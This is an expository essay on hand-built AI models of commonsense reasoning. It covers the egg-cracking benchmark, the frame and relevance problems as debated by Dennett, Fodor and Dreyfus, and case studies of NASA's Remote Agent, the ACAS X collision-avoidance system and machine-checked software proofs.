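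Besides deriving this outcome, a solution should contain general theories that other problems can reuse. It should also handle a wide range of variations, which directly test whether it is brittle. The cook may strike very fast or very slowly, or press the egg steadily against the bowl. The bowl may be upside down, smaller than the egg, or made of soft clay or loose-leaf paper. The egg may be hard-boiled, or the cook may try the procedure with a coconut or an M&M.

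Suppose an author begins with three axioms in the event calculus, which describes how events start and end facts:

1. If a cook hits an egg against a bowl with moderate force, the shell becomes cracked.
2. If the cook pulls apart a cracked shell, it becomes open.
3. If a shell opens above a bowl, the contents of the egg move into the bowl.

These are enough for the original scenario. Nothing in the axioms breaks a yolk, so by default the yolk is still unbroken at the end. But the same three axioms do badly on the variations:

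| Variation | What the axioms imply | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard blow | The shell stays whole | The shell shatters |
| Paper bowl | The shell cracks | The paper gives way |
| Hard-boiled egg | The contents fall into the bowl | The contents stay in one piece, and the cook has to peel off the shell |
| Bowl upside down | The contents end up in the bowl | They run down the outside onto the table |
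| Bowl smaller than the egg | All the contents end up in the bowl | Some of them overflow |

None of these answers comes with a warning. In the theory, the shell survives the hard blow because no axiom covers hard blows, so the default that facts persist keeps it intact. The paper bowl case differs because an axiom does cover it. The first axiom applies because a paper bowl is a bowl, just as MYCIN's rules applied to cholera because the bacterium was on its list.

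The author could add an exception for each row, but those exceptions would not cover a clay bowl or a chocolate egg. A more general repair replaces "egg" and "bowl" with properties of materials. An impact cracks a brittle object if the force exceeds what it can bear, and the force depends on how much the other object gives. This rule covers both paper and clay, but it requires a theory of stiffness and brittleness. The hard-boiled egg requires an account of what cooking does to liquids, and the last two rows require a theory of containers and flow, so describing an egg takes several of Hayes's clusters.

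The published solutions are therefore far longer than three axioms. Leora Morgenstern's *Mid-Sized Axiomatizations of Commonsense Problems* (2001) runs to 52 journal pages. Shanahan's *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning* takes 25 pages to present a solution in the event calculus, which he described as in the spirit of Hayes's manifesto. Vladimir Lifschitz presented a third solution in 1998. The page counts include discussion as well as axioms, but they give an idea of how much work it takes to describe a few seconds in a kitchen.

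Johnston and Williams (2007), in *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, judged all three solutions brittle under variations, but they were presenting a competing method and did not go through each variation for each solution. Their own program, Slick, simulates the egg instead of reasoning about it. It models the eggshell as 60 particles joined by 90 springy links. At each time step, it starts from each particle's previous position, applies momentum and then gravity, and breaks any link that stretches too far. It has no rule for cracks, because a crack is a row of broken links. To try a different bowl, the user changes the numbers for shape, stiffness and strength.

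This handles many variations with little extra work. But Johnston and Williams reported no formal comparison, and they found it tedious to tune the numbers until the shell cracked at a sensible height. Simulating cooking and rotting would also require new rules, though the existing ones could stay.

Simulation is also limited, because it needs a complete starting state. Davis gives the example of someone shaking a closed can half full of sand. A person infers at once that the sand stays in the can, and the same conclusion follows from a logical theory of containers. A simulator would need the position and shape of every grain and would have to calculate every collision. Its result would apply only to that one arrangement of sand.

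### McDermott's critique

In his 1987 paper *A Critique of Pure Reason*, Drew McDermott, who co-wrote the Yale shooting story, attacked the whole plan of writing axioms first and programs later. He had promoted the plan himself, and Davis counts two of his earlier publications among the significant statements of it.

McDermott asked how people who write axioms without a program can tell whether the axioms are any good. Their only test is to check that obvious conclusions follow by deduction. This test is useful if much of everyday reasoning is deduction, or close to it. McDermott had come to believe that it is not, so the test covers little of the reasoning the axioms are meant to support.

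Axioms about liquids may imply that an overflowing sink, a leaking pipe or a melted ice cube will leave a puddle on a kitchen floor. From the puddle, one can deduce at most that one of the listed causes occurred. A person looks at the sink, remembers last week's plumbing, and concludes that the pipe leaked. The person is choosing the best explanation, and no axiom about liquids describes how to do that. Planning also requires more than deduction, since a cook who decides to crack an egg can't prove that nothing will go wrong. Logics for default reasoning were supposed to handle such cases, but the shooting story had just shown how easily they gave the wrong result.

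The journal *Computational Intelligence* printed the paper with a set of replies, including Hayes's *A Critique of Pure Treason* and William Woods's *Don't Blame the Tool*. Davis later developed one defence in detail, arguing that Hayes's manifesto used logic to state precisely what a program should know and left open how the program should store or use that knowledge. Many readers had wrongly assumed that Hayes wanted programs to manipulate logical formulas with a theorem prover. Davis compares this use of logic to the formal definition of a programming language, which specifies what a correct compiler must do even though the compiler contains nothing that resembles the definition. He also cites Lifschitz's proof that STRIPS is sound.

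This answers the complaint that programs can't run on deduction alone, but not the complaint about testing. STRIPS had been producing plans for 15 years before Lifschitz's proof, so its history supports analysing a program that already works, not putting off writing one. Davis's third example, a simulator of planetary motion, supports Hayes better because Newton's theory is much older than computers. But astronomers had tested that theory against observations for centuries. Axioms can come before programs if there is another way to find their errors, and naive physics had very few such ways.

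### Small worlds

Davis's method supplies part of the missing test. The researcher picks a *microworld*, a small range of physical behaviour, and lists inferences about it that are correct and obvious to everyone. The researcher then defines a mathematical model and writes axioms, which must justify the listed inferences. The next step is to write programs, and the last is to broaden the theories and merge them.

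Davis also has a different aim from Hayes, who wanted to record what ordinary people believe. Hayes's aim led to disputes nobody could settle, and he told Davis about a two-hour debate over whether a picture hanging on a wall is "in" the room. Davis requires only that a theory give the answers people would give, so it may use concepts taught in school, such as volume. It can also leave out common mistakes, such as the belief that a ball leaving a circular track keeps curving.

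In *Pouring Liquids* (2010), Davis used this method to prove that someone can pour liquid from one container into another, given only qualitative information about the containers' shapes and slow movements. He has also proved that a blade that starts outside an object can't carve a sealed cavity inside it, and that someone can move a collection of small objects by loading them into a box and carrying it upright. A single proof of this kind covers every container that fits the description, including unmeasured ones, while a simulator would have to try them one at a time.

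However, the researcher who writes the axioms usually also picks the inferences used to test them, which makes the test weak. The Halo Pilot showed that a program can score much lower on an unseen exam than on the questions its builders used to refine it. Nobody tested the theories of pouring or carving on an unseen exam.

### From one scenario to the next

Merging the microworlds was the hard part. Davis's theory of carving treats a blade as if it annihilated the material it passes through, which is enough to prove the result about sealed cavities. The theory has no forces, so it doesn't require the blade to be sharp, and by its axioms a spoon could slice through a brick. In his microworld of liquids and solids, the solids never change shape. Cracking an egg involves a solid that breaks, a liquid that flows and a force that must be neither too weak nor too strong. An author can't simply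 combine the two sets of axioms, because "solids never change shape" is false once there is a blade, and neither set covers force. In McCarthy's terms, both theories are hard to extend.

Each simplification was sensible for its author's problem. If Davis had included forces in the theory of carving, the proof would have been longer and no more convincing. But the next problem usually depends on something that the previous author was right to ignore. Authors also simplify in different ways, which Johnston and Williams give as one reason why different authors' knowledge bases are hard to combine.

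It is also hard to decide how general to make each axiom. For example, a given amount of dough makes more cookies when it is rolled thinner. Davis shows that this can be a single axiom or a consequence of several others: rolling doesn't change the volume of the dough, volume is area times average thickness, and a larger area has room for more cookies. The single axiom is quicker to write but useless for anything except cookies. The general ones also explain why a can of paint covers a large wall more thinly than a small one. An author concerned only with cookies has no reason to do the extra work of writing general axioms, but an author who tries to cover everything may never reach specific cases like this one.

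Hayes made the same point with a set of variations on the shooting story, with a turkey called Fred as the victim. Miller and Morgenstern include the set in their collection. Someone loads a gun, heats a branding iron until it is red-hot, or fills a small cup with a volatile poison. Something then happens to the object before it reaches Fred. It may sit undisturbed for five minutes, spend two years in a safe, or go through a ten-ton stamping mill. Three objects and six such events make 18 cases. After two years in the safe, the gun is probably still loaded, but the iron is cold and the poison has evaporated. The default assumption that facts persist gives the right answer for the gun and the wrong one for the other two. To get all three right, a program needs facts about heat and evaporation that the gun story doesn't require.

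In 2017 Davis described the logical work on everyday physics as small and "somewhat scattershot", with no systematic framework, and noted that he had written a significant part of it himself. With so few people at work, the slow progress doesn't prove that Hayes's plan was impossible. Davis had earlier attributed the neglect of Hayes's manifesto mainly to the size of the project and the shortness of life, but he added that researchers who tried to follow it soon ran into fundamental difficulties. Hayes had written that within a good cluster, "assertions suggest themselves faster than one can write them down". Davis said this had never happened to him, and that in his experience the work was always slow and took great care to avoid gaps and unintended consequences.

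## Deciding what is relevant: the frame problem in philosophy

Suppose someone had finished Hayes's project and given a kitchen robot correct axioms for eggs, liquids, containers and everything else it might meet. Before each action, the robot would still have to find the few relevant facts without checking all the others. This is the *relevance problem*, which philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor also call the frame problem. Successor state axioms largely solved the logical frame problem, but not the relevance problem. They let a program prove that a painted block is still on the table, but give it no basis for considering the table rather than the date or the room temperature.

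In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Dennett illustrates the frame problem with a midnight snack. To make himself a turkey sandwich and pour a beer, he has to know that the turkey will come along when he carries the plate, and that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle. He also knows that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that a slice of bread is smaller than Mount Everest. Dennett thinks people know trillions of such things, yet he makes his snack without stopping to consider them.

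### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett imagines a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its knowledge base but does not infer that pulling the wagon out will also bring out the bomb. It misses an indirect effect of its action, as in the ramification problem.

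The designers then build R1D1, which works out the consequences of its actions before acting. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. It has just started to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels when the bomb explodes. R1D1 made no false deductions, and given enough time it would have reached the deduction about the bomb, but nothing in its design put that deduction ahead of the others.

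The next model, R2D1, has a method for labelling each consequence as relevant or irrelevant. It is still outside the room, adding irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off. R2D1 has to derive each consequence before labelling it, so it does all of R1D1's work and the labelling as well. Programs based on ordinary logic are prone to this because every added axiom permits new conclusions and removes none, an observation Dennett quotes from Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory. If the builders add an axiom that wall colours are irrelevant, the program can still prove that the walls stay the same colour, and it can now also prove that this doesn't matter.

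A faster computer would help less than one might expect, because the danger follows only from two facts together, that the bomb is on the wagon and that the wagon will move. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, and a robot that checked a thousand pairs a second would need about 16 years to check them all. A 2010 post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, *global workspace beats frame problem*, adds that there are infinitely many sentences to sort through. If the wheels turn fewer than 100 times, for instance, they also turn fewer than 101 times, fewer than 102 times, and so on.

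Dennett argues that better knowledge wouldn't save the robot either. Suppose R1D1 has the exact probability of every effect: 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.5 that the door will open inward, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to pick out the last of these in time. Dennett therefore denies that the relevance problem is just the problem of induction, the question of how experience can justify beliefs about the future.

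Dennett accepted that a robot would sometimes make mistakes. People who have carefully planned how to move a piano still get stuck, and he suspected that they avoid worse trouble partly by checking their progress often. But he thought a robot should at least be surprised if someone has glued its beer glass to the shelf. Minsky and Roger Schank proposed giving programs stereotypes of common situations, with the features that normally matter in each. Dennett thought such programs did well as long as events followed the stereotype or an expected variation. When events took a stranger turn, the programs couldn't recover, and a designer had to add the new case by hand.

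### Fodor and the fridgeon

Gryz (2013) shows in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* that R2D1's designers couldn't label every fact as relevant or irrelevant in advance, because relevance depends on the situation. If the battery is on the floor, it doesn't matter to the rescue that the bomb is on the wagon. Even if the robot has always ignored the temperature outside the room, a reading of −100°C would matter, because the cold would freeze the bomb and the robot could safely pull out the wagon.

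Fodor argued that relevance depends in this way on everything else a reasoner believes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any belief may bear on a decision, given suitable other beliefs. Analogies are the clearest case, because they connect subjects that seemed to have nothing to do with each other.
2. A reasoner therefore can't exclude any of its beliefs in advance.
3. It has far too many beliefs to go through them all, even when it only has to decide whether a cloudy sky calls for an umbrella.
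4. If it considers only some of them, it needs a way to choose, and choosing well already requires a judgement about what is relevant.

Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He thought it didn't affect processes such as early vision, which draw on a limited range of information. But he considered it a fundamental barrier to explaining the rest of thought as computation.

One reply is that most facts don't change, so a program can update only the few that do, as STRIPS did. Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy. Fodor objected by inventing a property. He called a particle a *fridgeon* whenever his fridge is on, so switching off the fridge changes every particle in the universe. Whether most facts stay the same therefore depends on which properties one counts. A rule that only compares the facts before and after an action can't separate being a fridgeon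 from the properties worth tracking.

A hand-built program would never have to deal with fridgeons, because no builder would include them in an ontology. The sleeping dog strategy therefore relies on people having already judged which properties matter. Natural properties can raise the same problem. Gryz points out that the location of an elementary particle, a perfectly natural property, changes even more often than whether the particle is a fridgeon. People ignore both because neither matters to what they are doing, so Fodor's puzzle about properties is another case of the relevance problem.

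Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, give a reason for leaving fridgeons out. Nothing further follows from inferring that a particle is a fridgeon. But if some food is refrigerated, it will keep longer and taste different, and these facts have consequences of their own. A reasoner could favour properties that have further consequences, without first surveying all its beliefs. This test excludes fridgeons but not every useless idea, since, as Sperber and Wilson acknowledge, astrology is also rich in consequences.

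### Dreyfus on skilled agents

Hubert Dreyfus thought the frame problem came from the way AI researchers pictured thinking. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, recalls that Minsky expected a few million facts to be enough for common sense. Dreyfus thought the difficulty was knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation, and that grouping facts into stereotypes of typical situations left this problem unsolved. To use its list of facts about birthday parties, a program must first recognise that it is at one. To do that, it must pick out the features that identify a party, which requires another stereotype, and so on without end.

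Dreyfus, following the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, argues that experience changes how a city looks to people who know it well. A junction might look like the place to turn left. If the turn works out badly, they learn to see a difference between junctions that used to look alike. In his view, they find their way without consulting a stored list of facts, so they never have to sort the relevant facts from the rest. Gryz compares this view to the case of the phases of Venus, which were a mystery until astronomers put the sun at the centre.

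Some researchers built robots and programs on similar ideas. Rodney Brooks's robots at MIT continually consulted their sensors instead of a stored description of the world, which could have gone out of date. Phil Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a video game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Its rules referred to whatever was playing a certain role, such as the block close enough to kick, rather than to particular objects. Dreyfus argued that neither approach had solved the problem, because the designers had decided in advance which few features could matter.

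Dreyfus himself, then, thought that getting rid of the list of facts was not enough. He had more hope for the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's models of the brain. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dreyfus never explained how people's background familiarity with the world lets them work out what is relevant. In *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, Salay objects to his further conclusion that AI should do without representations.

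The regress is a serious problem for a program that needs another written description every time it recognises something. It is less serious if the regress ends in perception, as Dreyfus thought it does in people. A vision system trained on photographs might recognise the birthday party without another hand-written stereotype, and then activate a hand-written list of facts about parties.

### A new problem under an old name

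Hayes retorted that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". McDermott protested that the philosophers' problems had nothing to do with the original one. In a 1985 note, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy proposed keeping the name for the narrow problem and finding another for the wider one. He agreed with McDermott that default reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem. The shooting story, which McDermott and Hanks published a year later, showed that this was premature.

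Hayes and McDermott were right that the logical problem and the relevance problem are different, so solving the first leaves the second unsolved. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the two only superficially related, but holds that researchers who want to explain human thought as computation must still meet the philosophers' challenges.

McDermott's practical answer was the sleeping dog strategy, together with the observation that people make mistakes too. The encyclopedia illustrates the strategy with a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. The robot updates the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard without considering whether there is a spoon in the cup. This saves a lot of work, but if there is a spoon, the robot's knowledge base now lists the wrong location for it.

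McCarthy's note also connects the problem with brittleness. He observed that existing programs worked because their builders had debugged the particular set of facts the programs used. Adding another true fact might cause a program that had drawn only true conclusions to draw false ones. The builders had in effect solved the relevance problem for the program by choosing which true facts to leave out.

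### A shared workspace

In *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, Shanahan and Baars (2005) accept that the philosophers have found a genuine problem, but deny that a huge store of beliefs makes it insoluble. In a well-organised index, the number of steps needed to find an item grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, so finding one belief among a billion takes about 30 comparisons. They call the design of Dennett's robot absurd because it works through irrelevant consequences one by one.

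An index can find only what is in it, however, and R1's knowledge base didn't contain the sentence that the bomb would leave with the battery. Shanahan and Baars acknowledge that a relevant belief may lie hidden among the consequences of others. Their solution comes from Baars's theory of consciousness. Many specialised processes run at the same time and compete to put information into a *global workspace*, which broadcasts it to all of them. In Dennett's story, this might work as follows:

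1. The plan to pull out the wagon enters the workspace, and every process receives it.
2. A process that deals with carrying things works out that the bomb will move with the wagon. A process that deals with colours has nothing to contribute.
3. The conclusion about the bomb wins the competition for the workspace, which broadcasts it.
4. A process that deals with danger responds, and the robot looks for a way to take the battery off the wagon first.

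No part of the system has to go through a list of irrelevant consequences. If the processes really run in parallel, adding more of them need not slow the robot down much. Shanahan, in *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, describes the key insight as leaving the parallel processes to determine what is relevant.

This is a good reply to the claim that searching so many beliefs must take too long, but it explains less fully how the right process wins. In his encyclopedia entry, Shanahan points out that a search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins. The mystery is how a reasoner could know to look up those two things. In a workspace, the specialised processes have to work this out, and people who write those processes by hand must foresee what each one should respond to. In Gryz's case of the frozen bomb, if nobody has written a process that connects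 cold with explosives, the temperature will never enter the workspace.

### Good enough for people

Fodor thought that people deciding what to believe use all the relevant evidence available to them. Sperber and Wilson reply that nobody does. In their example, someone decides to cook osso bucco for Granny because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in the dish. The cook doesn't think of her remark that one can't find good veal any more. The decision is reasonable even though it leaves out relevant evidence. Pylyshyn (1994), in *The frame problem blues. Once more, with feeling*, reports a similar view, that AI doesn't need to solve the frame problem because humans don't solve it either and get along as best they can.

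Sperber and Wilson propose that the mind weighs how much a piece of information changes a person's beliefs against the effort of processing it. A person starts with whatever is easiest to notice or remember and continues until the changes in belief no longer justify the effort. Another line of thought then takes over. This gives the mind a rule for when to stop thinking. Sperber and Wilson admit that the rule would cut off some lines of thought with great hidden potential, but they note that individuals do very rarely make scientific discoveries.

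Fodor answered proposals of this kind by saying that human limits explain why a reasoner has to stop somewhere, but not how it stops in the right place. Sperber and Wilson's partial reply is that evolution and learning have made people quick to notice sudden noises and other people's faces, and to recall what they know about snakes when they see one. Information that comes easily is therefore more likely than most to be relevant. A hand-built program has no such history, so its builders have to arrange for the right facts to come up first, and to do that they must again judge in advance what will matter.

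### Whether the problem counts against hand-built models

Dennett thought the wider frame problem was everyone's problem, and that AI deserved credit for discovering it. Shanahan and Baars cite an argument that neural networks also face it if they are to explain how people systematically combine ideas. If this is right, the problem is no reason to prefer another kind of system to a hand-built model. Dreyfus disagreed. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, summarises his view as being that the problem results partly from assuming that representations guide intelligent behaviour. If that is right, it counts heavily against hand-built models, since they consist of explicit representations.

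Both positions are partly right. Any reasoner with little time and a lot of information has to ignore most of it, but a hand-built model can ignore only what its builders have arranged for it to ignore. They may do this through the ontology, a stereotype or a process trigger, and each of these has a scope, just as a rule does. Deciding what to ignore is often manageable within a fixed scope. MYCIN didn't have to decide whether the weather was relevant to meningitis, because its builders had chosen what it could ask. The relevance problem therefore matters little for the weak form of the assumption, but it does matter for the strong form, which concerns the open world.

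To show that the strong form is hopeless, Fodor would have to establish that a reliable reasoner must consider all its beliefs. The dinner for Granny suggests that people don't, and his argument may rule out only a standard of rationality that nobody meets. Dreyfus would need an example of a system that copes with changing relevance without searching explicit facts, and evidence that this is why it copes. Brooks's robots and Pengi were not such examples. Language models are more promising candidates. Several of those tested in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) scored consistently well at judging which of ten facts about a city affected the route to a library.

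Even if Hayes and McDermott are right about what "frame problem" should mean, that doesn't show hand-built models are dependable in the open world. To show this, someone would have to build a program whose hand-written shortcuts, whether stereotypes, heuristics or workspace processes, still pick out the relevant facts in situations the builders didn't foresee.

The program would also have to indicate when its shortcuts had failed. People overlook things too, but Dennett's piano movers can at least see that the piano is stuck. A shortcut that leaves out a fact may also leave out the only evidence that something is wrong. If R1 has a rule to consider only the battery and the wagon, it will follow the same plan whether or not the bomb is on the wagon, and nothing in that plan will show that it has ignored anything.

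## Where hand-built models have been dependable

Hand-built models have worked well where engineers could choose or arrange surroundings in which very little matters, unlike the room Dennett's robot faced, where almost anything might. This has been true even when mistakes have serious consequences. MYCIN did well on meningitis, and XCON saved its owner millions of dollars a year. Three later cases are better evidence because engineers documented how each could fail: a space probe, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft and a set of proofs about software.

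### A spacecraft run from a model of its parts

In May 1999 NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. Operators normally send a spacecraft long sequences of timed commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours or spending an hour a day working out the probe's position from pictures of asteroids.

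*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes a program for controlling a spacecraft, with three main parts. A planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks, an executive turned the tasks into commands, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone worked out the hardware's condition and suggested repairs. All three relied on written models of the spacecraft. The planner's model specified that the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it, so a plan to take a picture also included any turn needed to aim the camera.

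Livingstone's model covered 57 components of 12 kinds and listed the modes that each kind could be in. A switch had seven modes, including on, off, stuck on, stuck off and unknown. To make a diagnosis, Livingstone looked for a combination of modes that was consistent with the commands and the sensor readings. Suppose the executive commands a switch to turn off:

1. The switch's position sensor still reads "on", so either the switch or the sensor has failed.
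2. If the switch is stuck on, current should still be flowing through it. If only the sensor is stuck, the current should have stopped.
3. A separate current sensor shows that it has stopped.
4. A stuck position sensor explains all the readings. A stuck switch explains them only if the current sensor has failed as well, so the single fault is the better diagnosis.

Nobody has to write a rule for this combination of readings, whereas the builders of an expert system would. The same description of a switch could be used for both diagnosis and repair, the kind of reuse that McCarthy found lacking in if-then rules.

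Livingstone's "unknown" mode represented faults that nobody had described. In that mode, a current sensor's reading could have any value. The model also included switches that Remote Agent never operated, so that it could request an abort of the experiment if the power system entered a state outside the program's scope. MYCIN had no comparable way to recognize that a case of cholera was outside its scope.

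Remote Agent took control on Monday, May 17. During the week it handled several faults that the team simulated with false readings. When a camera switch appeared to be stuck on, it made a new plan that left the camera running. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* describes how it correctly traced a fault to a sensor instead of the device being monitored, and switched to other thrusters when one seemed stuck. By Friday it had met all its test objectives. The test is good evidence that the method could run a spacecraft, but weaker evidence of long-term reliability, since the program was in control for less than two days in all.

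### The fault that testing missed

On Tuesday morning Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine. The spacecraft was in no danger, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. Two of its tasks were waiting for each other, a condition called deadlock. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how it happened:

1. The first task checked a counter to see whether a new event had occurred. None had, so the task was about to go to sleep until one did.
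2. Before it did so, the second task signalled an event.
3. The first task had already made its check, so it went to sleep anyway and missed the signal.
4. The second task was now waiting for a signal from the first, which would never come.

The programmers should have prevented any interruption between the check and the sleep. The error was in the program that carried out the plans, not in the model of the spacecraft.

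The deadlock required an event to arrive in a very short gap, and it had not occurred in more than 300 hours of testing on the flight system's test equipment. A test tries only the timings that happen to come up, while a *model checker* explores every order in which the steps of a simplified version of the program can occur. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues had used a model checker on another part of the executive and found five errors, one of which had the same pattern as the later deadlock. But they were evaluating the technique and had no mandate to check the whole program, and the code that failed in flight was written after they had finished. The same group received the source code on the Friday after the failure and found the deadlock by Sunday.

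Bernard and colleagues add that their tests had concentrated on the models, assuming this would also test the programs that reasoned with them. There were good reasons to worry about the models. Testers had assumed that the spacecraft would never need more than 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. When the project shortened the experiment from six days to two, this removed the slack time between tasks, and the planner sometimes failed to find a plan within its time limit. The team could not test all 172,800 moments at which the planner might have to replan, so they picked 88 at or near the points where the shape of the plan would change. From the results they estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5 percent of possible starting times, and they prepared a procedure in case it did.

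In a second surprise during Friday's run, a message about the ion engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so the program's record of the engine no longer matched the engine's real state. The mismatch did no harm. The team had known lost messages could cause this and could have had the software repeat each reading periodically, but had ruled the problem out of scope. The same kind of error arises when a cleaner moves a block overnight, and here it occurred even on a machine whose parts people had designed and listed.

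If Remote Agent went wrong, ground controllers or the probe's ordinary fault-protection software could shut it down with a single command. Remote Agent reacted to faults at a slightly lower threshold than the ordinary software, so it could try to deal with them first, but if it took too long, the ordinary software would terminate it and take over. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, say this control was important in convincing the project to let Remote Agent fly.

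Remote Agent cost $8 million, including its reusable reasoning programs. Bernard and colleagues still found it difficult to specify exactly where it was guaranteed to act correctly. Parts of its model could interact unexpectedly, because the people who wrote them might have relied on different unstated assumptions.

### A table of advice for pilots

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry TCAS, a device that tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. It uses rules to extend both flight paths in a straight line and, if they would pass too close too soon, to work out which manoeuvre would separate the aircraft, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a successor, ACAS X, in which people specify a probabilistic model of encounters and a computer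 calculates the best advice for every situation in that model.

The model is a *Markov decision process*, which has four ingredients:

- The *states* describe the aircraft's positions and velocities. There may be as many as 10 million.
- The *actions* are the possible pieces of advice, including none.
- The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action.
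- The *costs* are high for a near collision and low for an alert, with extra costs for such things as reversing earlier advice.

The computer works backward from the moment of closest approach. Suppose a near collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 1. In some state one step before that moment, the chance of a near collision is 3 percent without an alert and 1 percent if the pilot gets the advice to climb. The expected costs are:

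- No alert: 0.03 × 10,000 = 300
- Climb: 1 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 101

The best action is to climb, which gives the state a cost of 101. The computer uses this cost to work out the best action one step earlier, and repeats the process until it has filled a table covering every state. Filling the table took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. Once a second during flight, the system estimates the current state from its sensors, allowing for their errors, and looks up the best action in the table.

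The 2012 design of ACAS X starts its optimisation from an explicit model, although MGHPCC's *ACAS X* describes the family of systems as using machine learning. The model's assumptions carry over into the advice, as Kochenderfer and colleagues show with a simplified version in which pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. The resulting table never issues an alert in the last five seconds before a possible collision, because under that assumption an alert would be useless by then. But a pilot who reacted in two seconds might have avoided the other aircraft, so the real model allows for a wide range of response times.

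The ACAS X team replayed more than 100,000 encounters from radar recordings and compared the system's advice with that of TCAS. They also generated artificial encounters, because near collisions are too rare for recordings alone to give a reliable estimate of risk. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe this kind of test, in which a statistical model generates the aircraft's movements, a simulation adds the sensors and the avoidance logic, and the testers record what happens. The ACAS X team added deliberately difficult encounters and simulated mistakes by pilots and controllers.

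The *risk ratio* is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. It was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, so the new system nearly halved the remaining risk. It also issued 40 percent fewer alerts overall, but the results depended on the type of encounter:

| Type of encounter | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft intentionally 500 feet apart in altitude | 42,079 | 18,598 |
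| Aircraft intentionally 1,000 feet apart in altitude | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to closely spaced parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

ACAS X did worse on parallel approaches because the model used to calculate the table did not explicitly include them. Two aircraft descending side by side towards neighbouring runways are close together on purpose, and the situation is dangerous only if somebody makes a mistake. The model did not represent that purpose, so the system treated many normal landings as threats and issued too many warnings. This failure was easy to notice, but unnecessary alerts distract pilots and may teach them to distrust the device. Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed treating an aircraft on the neighbouring approach differently while keeping full protection against all others.

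These results came from simulations during development, before a flight test planned for 2013. The radar recordings contained only encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert, so they were better for finding unnecessary alerts than for finding dangers that TCAS had missed. The team had to study those missed dangers with artificial encounters.

### Proofs about software

A machine-checked proof gives stronger assurance about a narrower subject. Engineers write a mathematical model of how a computer executes a program, state a property the program should have, and produce a proof that it has that property. A separate program then checks every step of the proof. This used to take so much expert labour that few projects attempted it. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

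Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. It also found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, notes that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. OSS-Fuzz looks for crashes by running small test programs on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope of the results, which amounts to a theorem of this form:

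A single-threaded test program with an input smaller than 64 MB exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code), if it runs on a RISC-V processor under Linux and both behave as the model describes.

No amount of testing could establish this, because the number of different inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. The theorem's stated limits exclude a 70 MB file or a program that runs several tasks at once. Remote Agent's deadlock involved two tasks, so a theorem restricted to single-threaded programs would not have ruled it out.

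The choice of processor is another limit. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 processors are much more widely used than RISC-V ones but harder to model. Leip's team has proved how one complete x86 program behaves under Linux. The proof concerns the compiled program, so it holds even if the compiler mistranslated the source code, but it still depends on the model of the processor.

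The theorem's conclusion is also limited, since a library that turned every photograph upside down could satisfy it as long as the program exited normally. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and that people mean very different things by the term. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that AI has made proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck is choosing the model, the assumptions and the property. Builders of knowledge bases have long faced these problems. But a proof fails if it needs an assumption that nobody has stated, whereas MYCIN's rules ran just as smoothly when their assumptions were unstated.

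Stating a limit does not enforce it, however. If someone gives one of these programs a 70 MB file, it will still run, but the guarantee will not apply. A few extra lines of code could reject files over the limit. Checking that the processor still matches the model would be much harder.

### Conditions for dependable use

Four conditions help explain these results. People built the surroundings or could restrict them, only a few kinds of event could occur, the builders wrote down the scope, and something checked for situations outside it or took over when they arose. The cases meet the conditions to different degrees:

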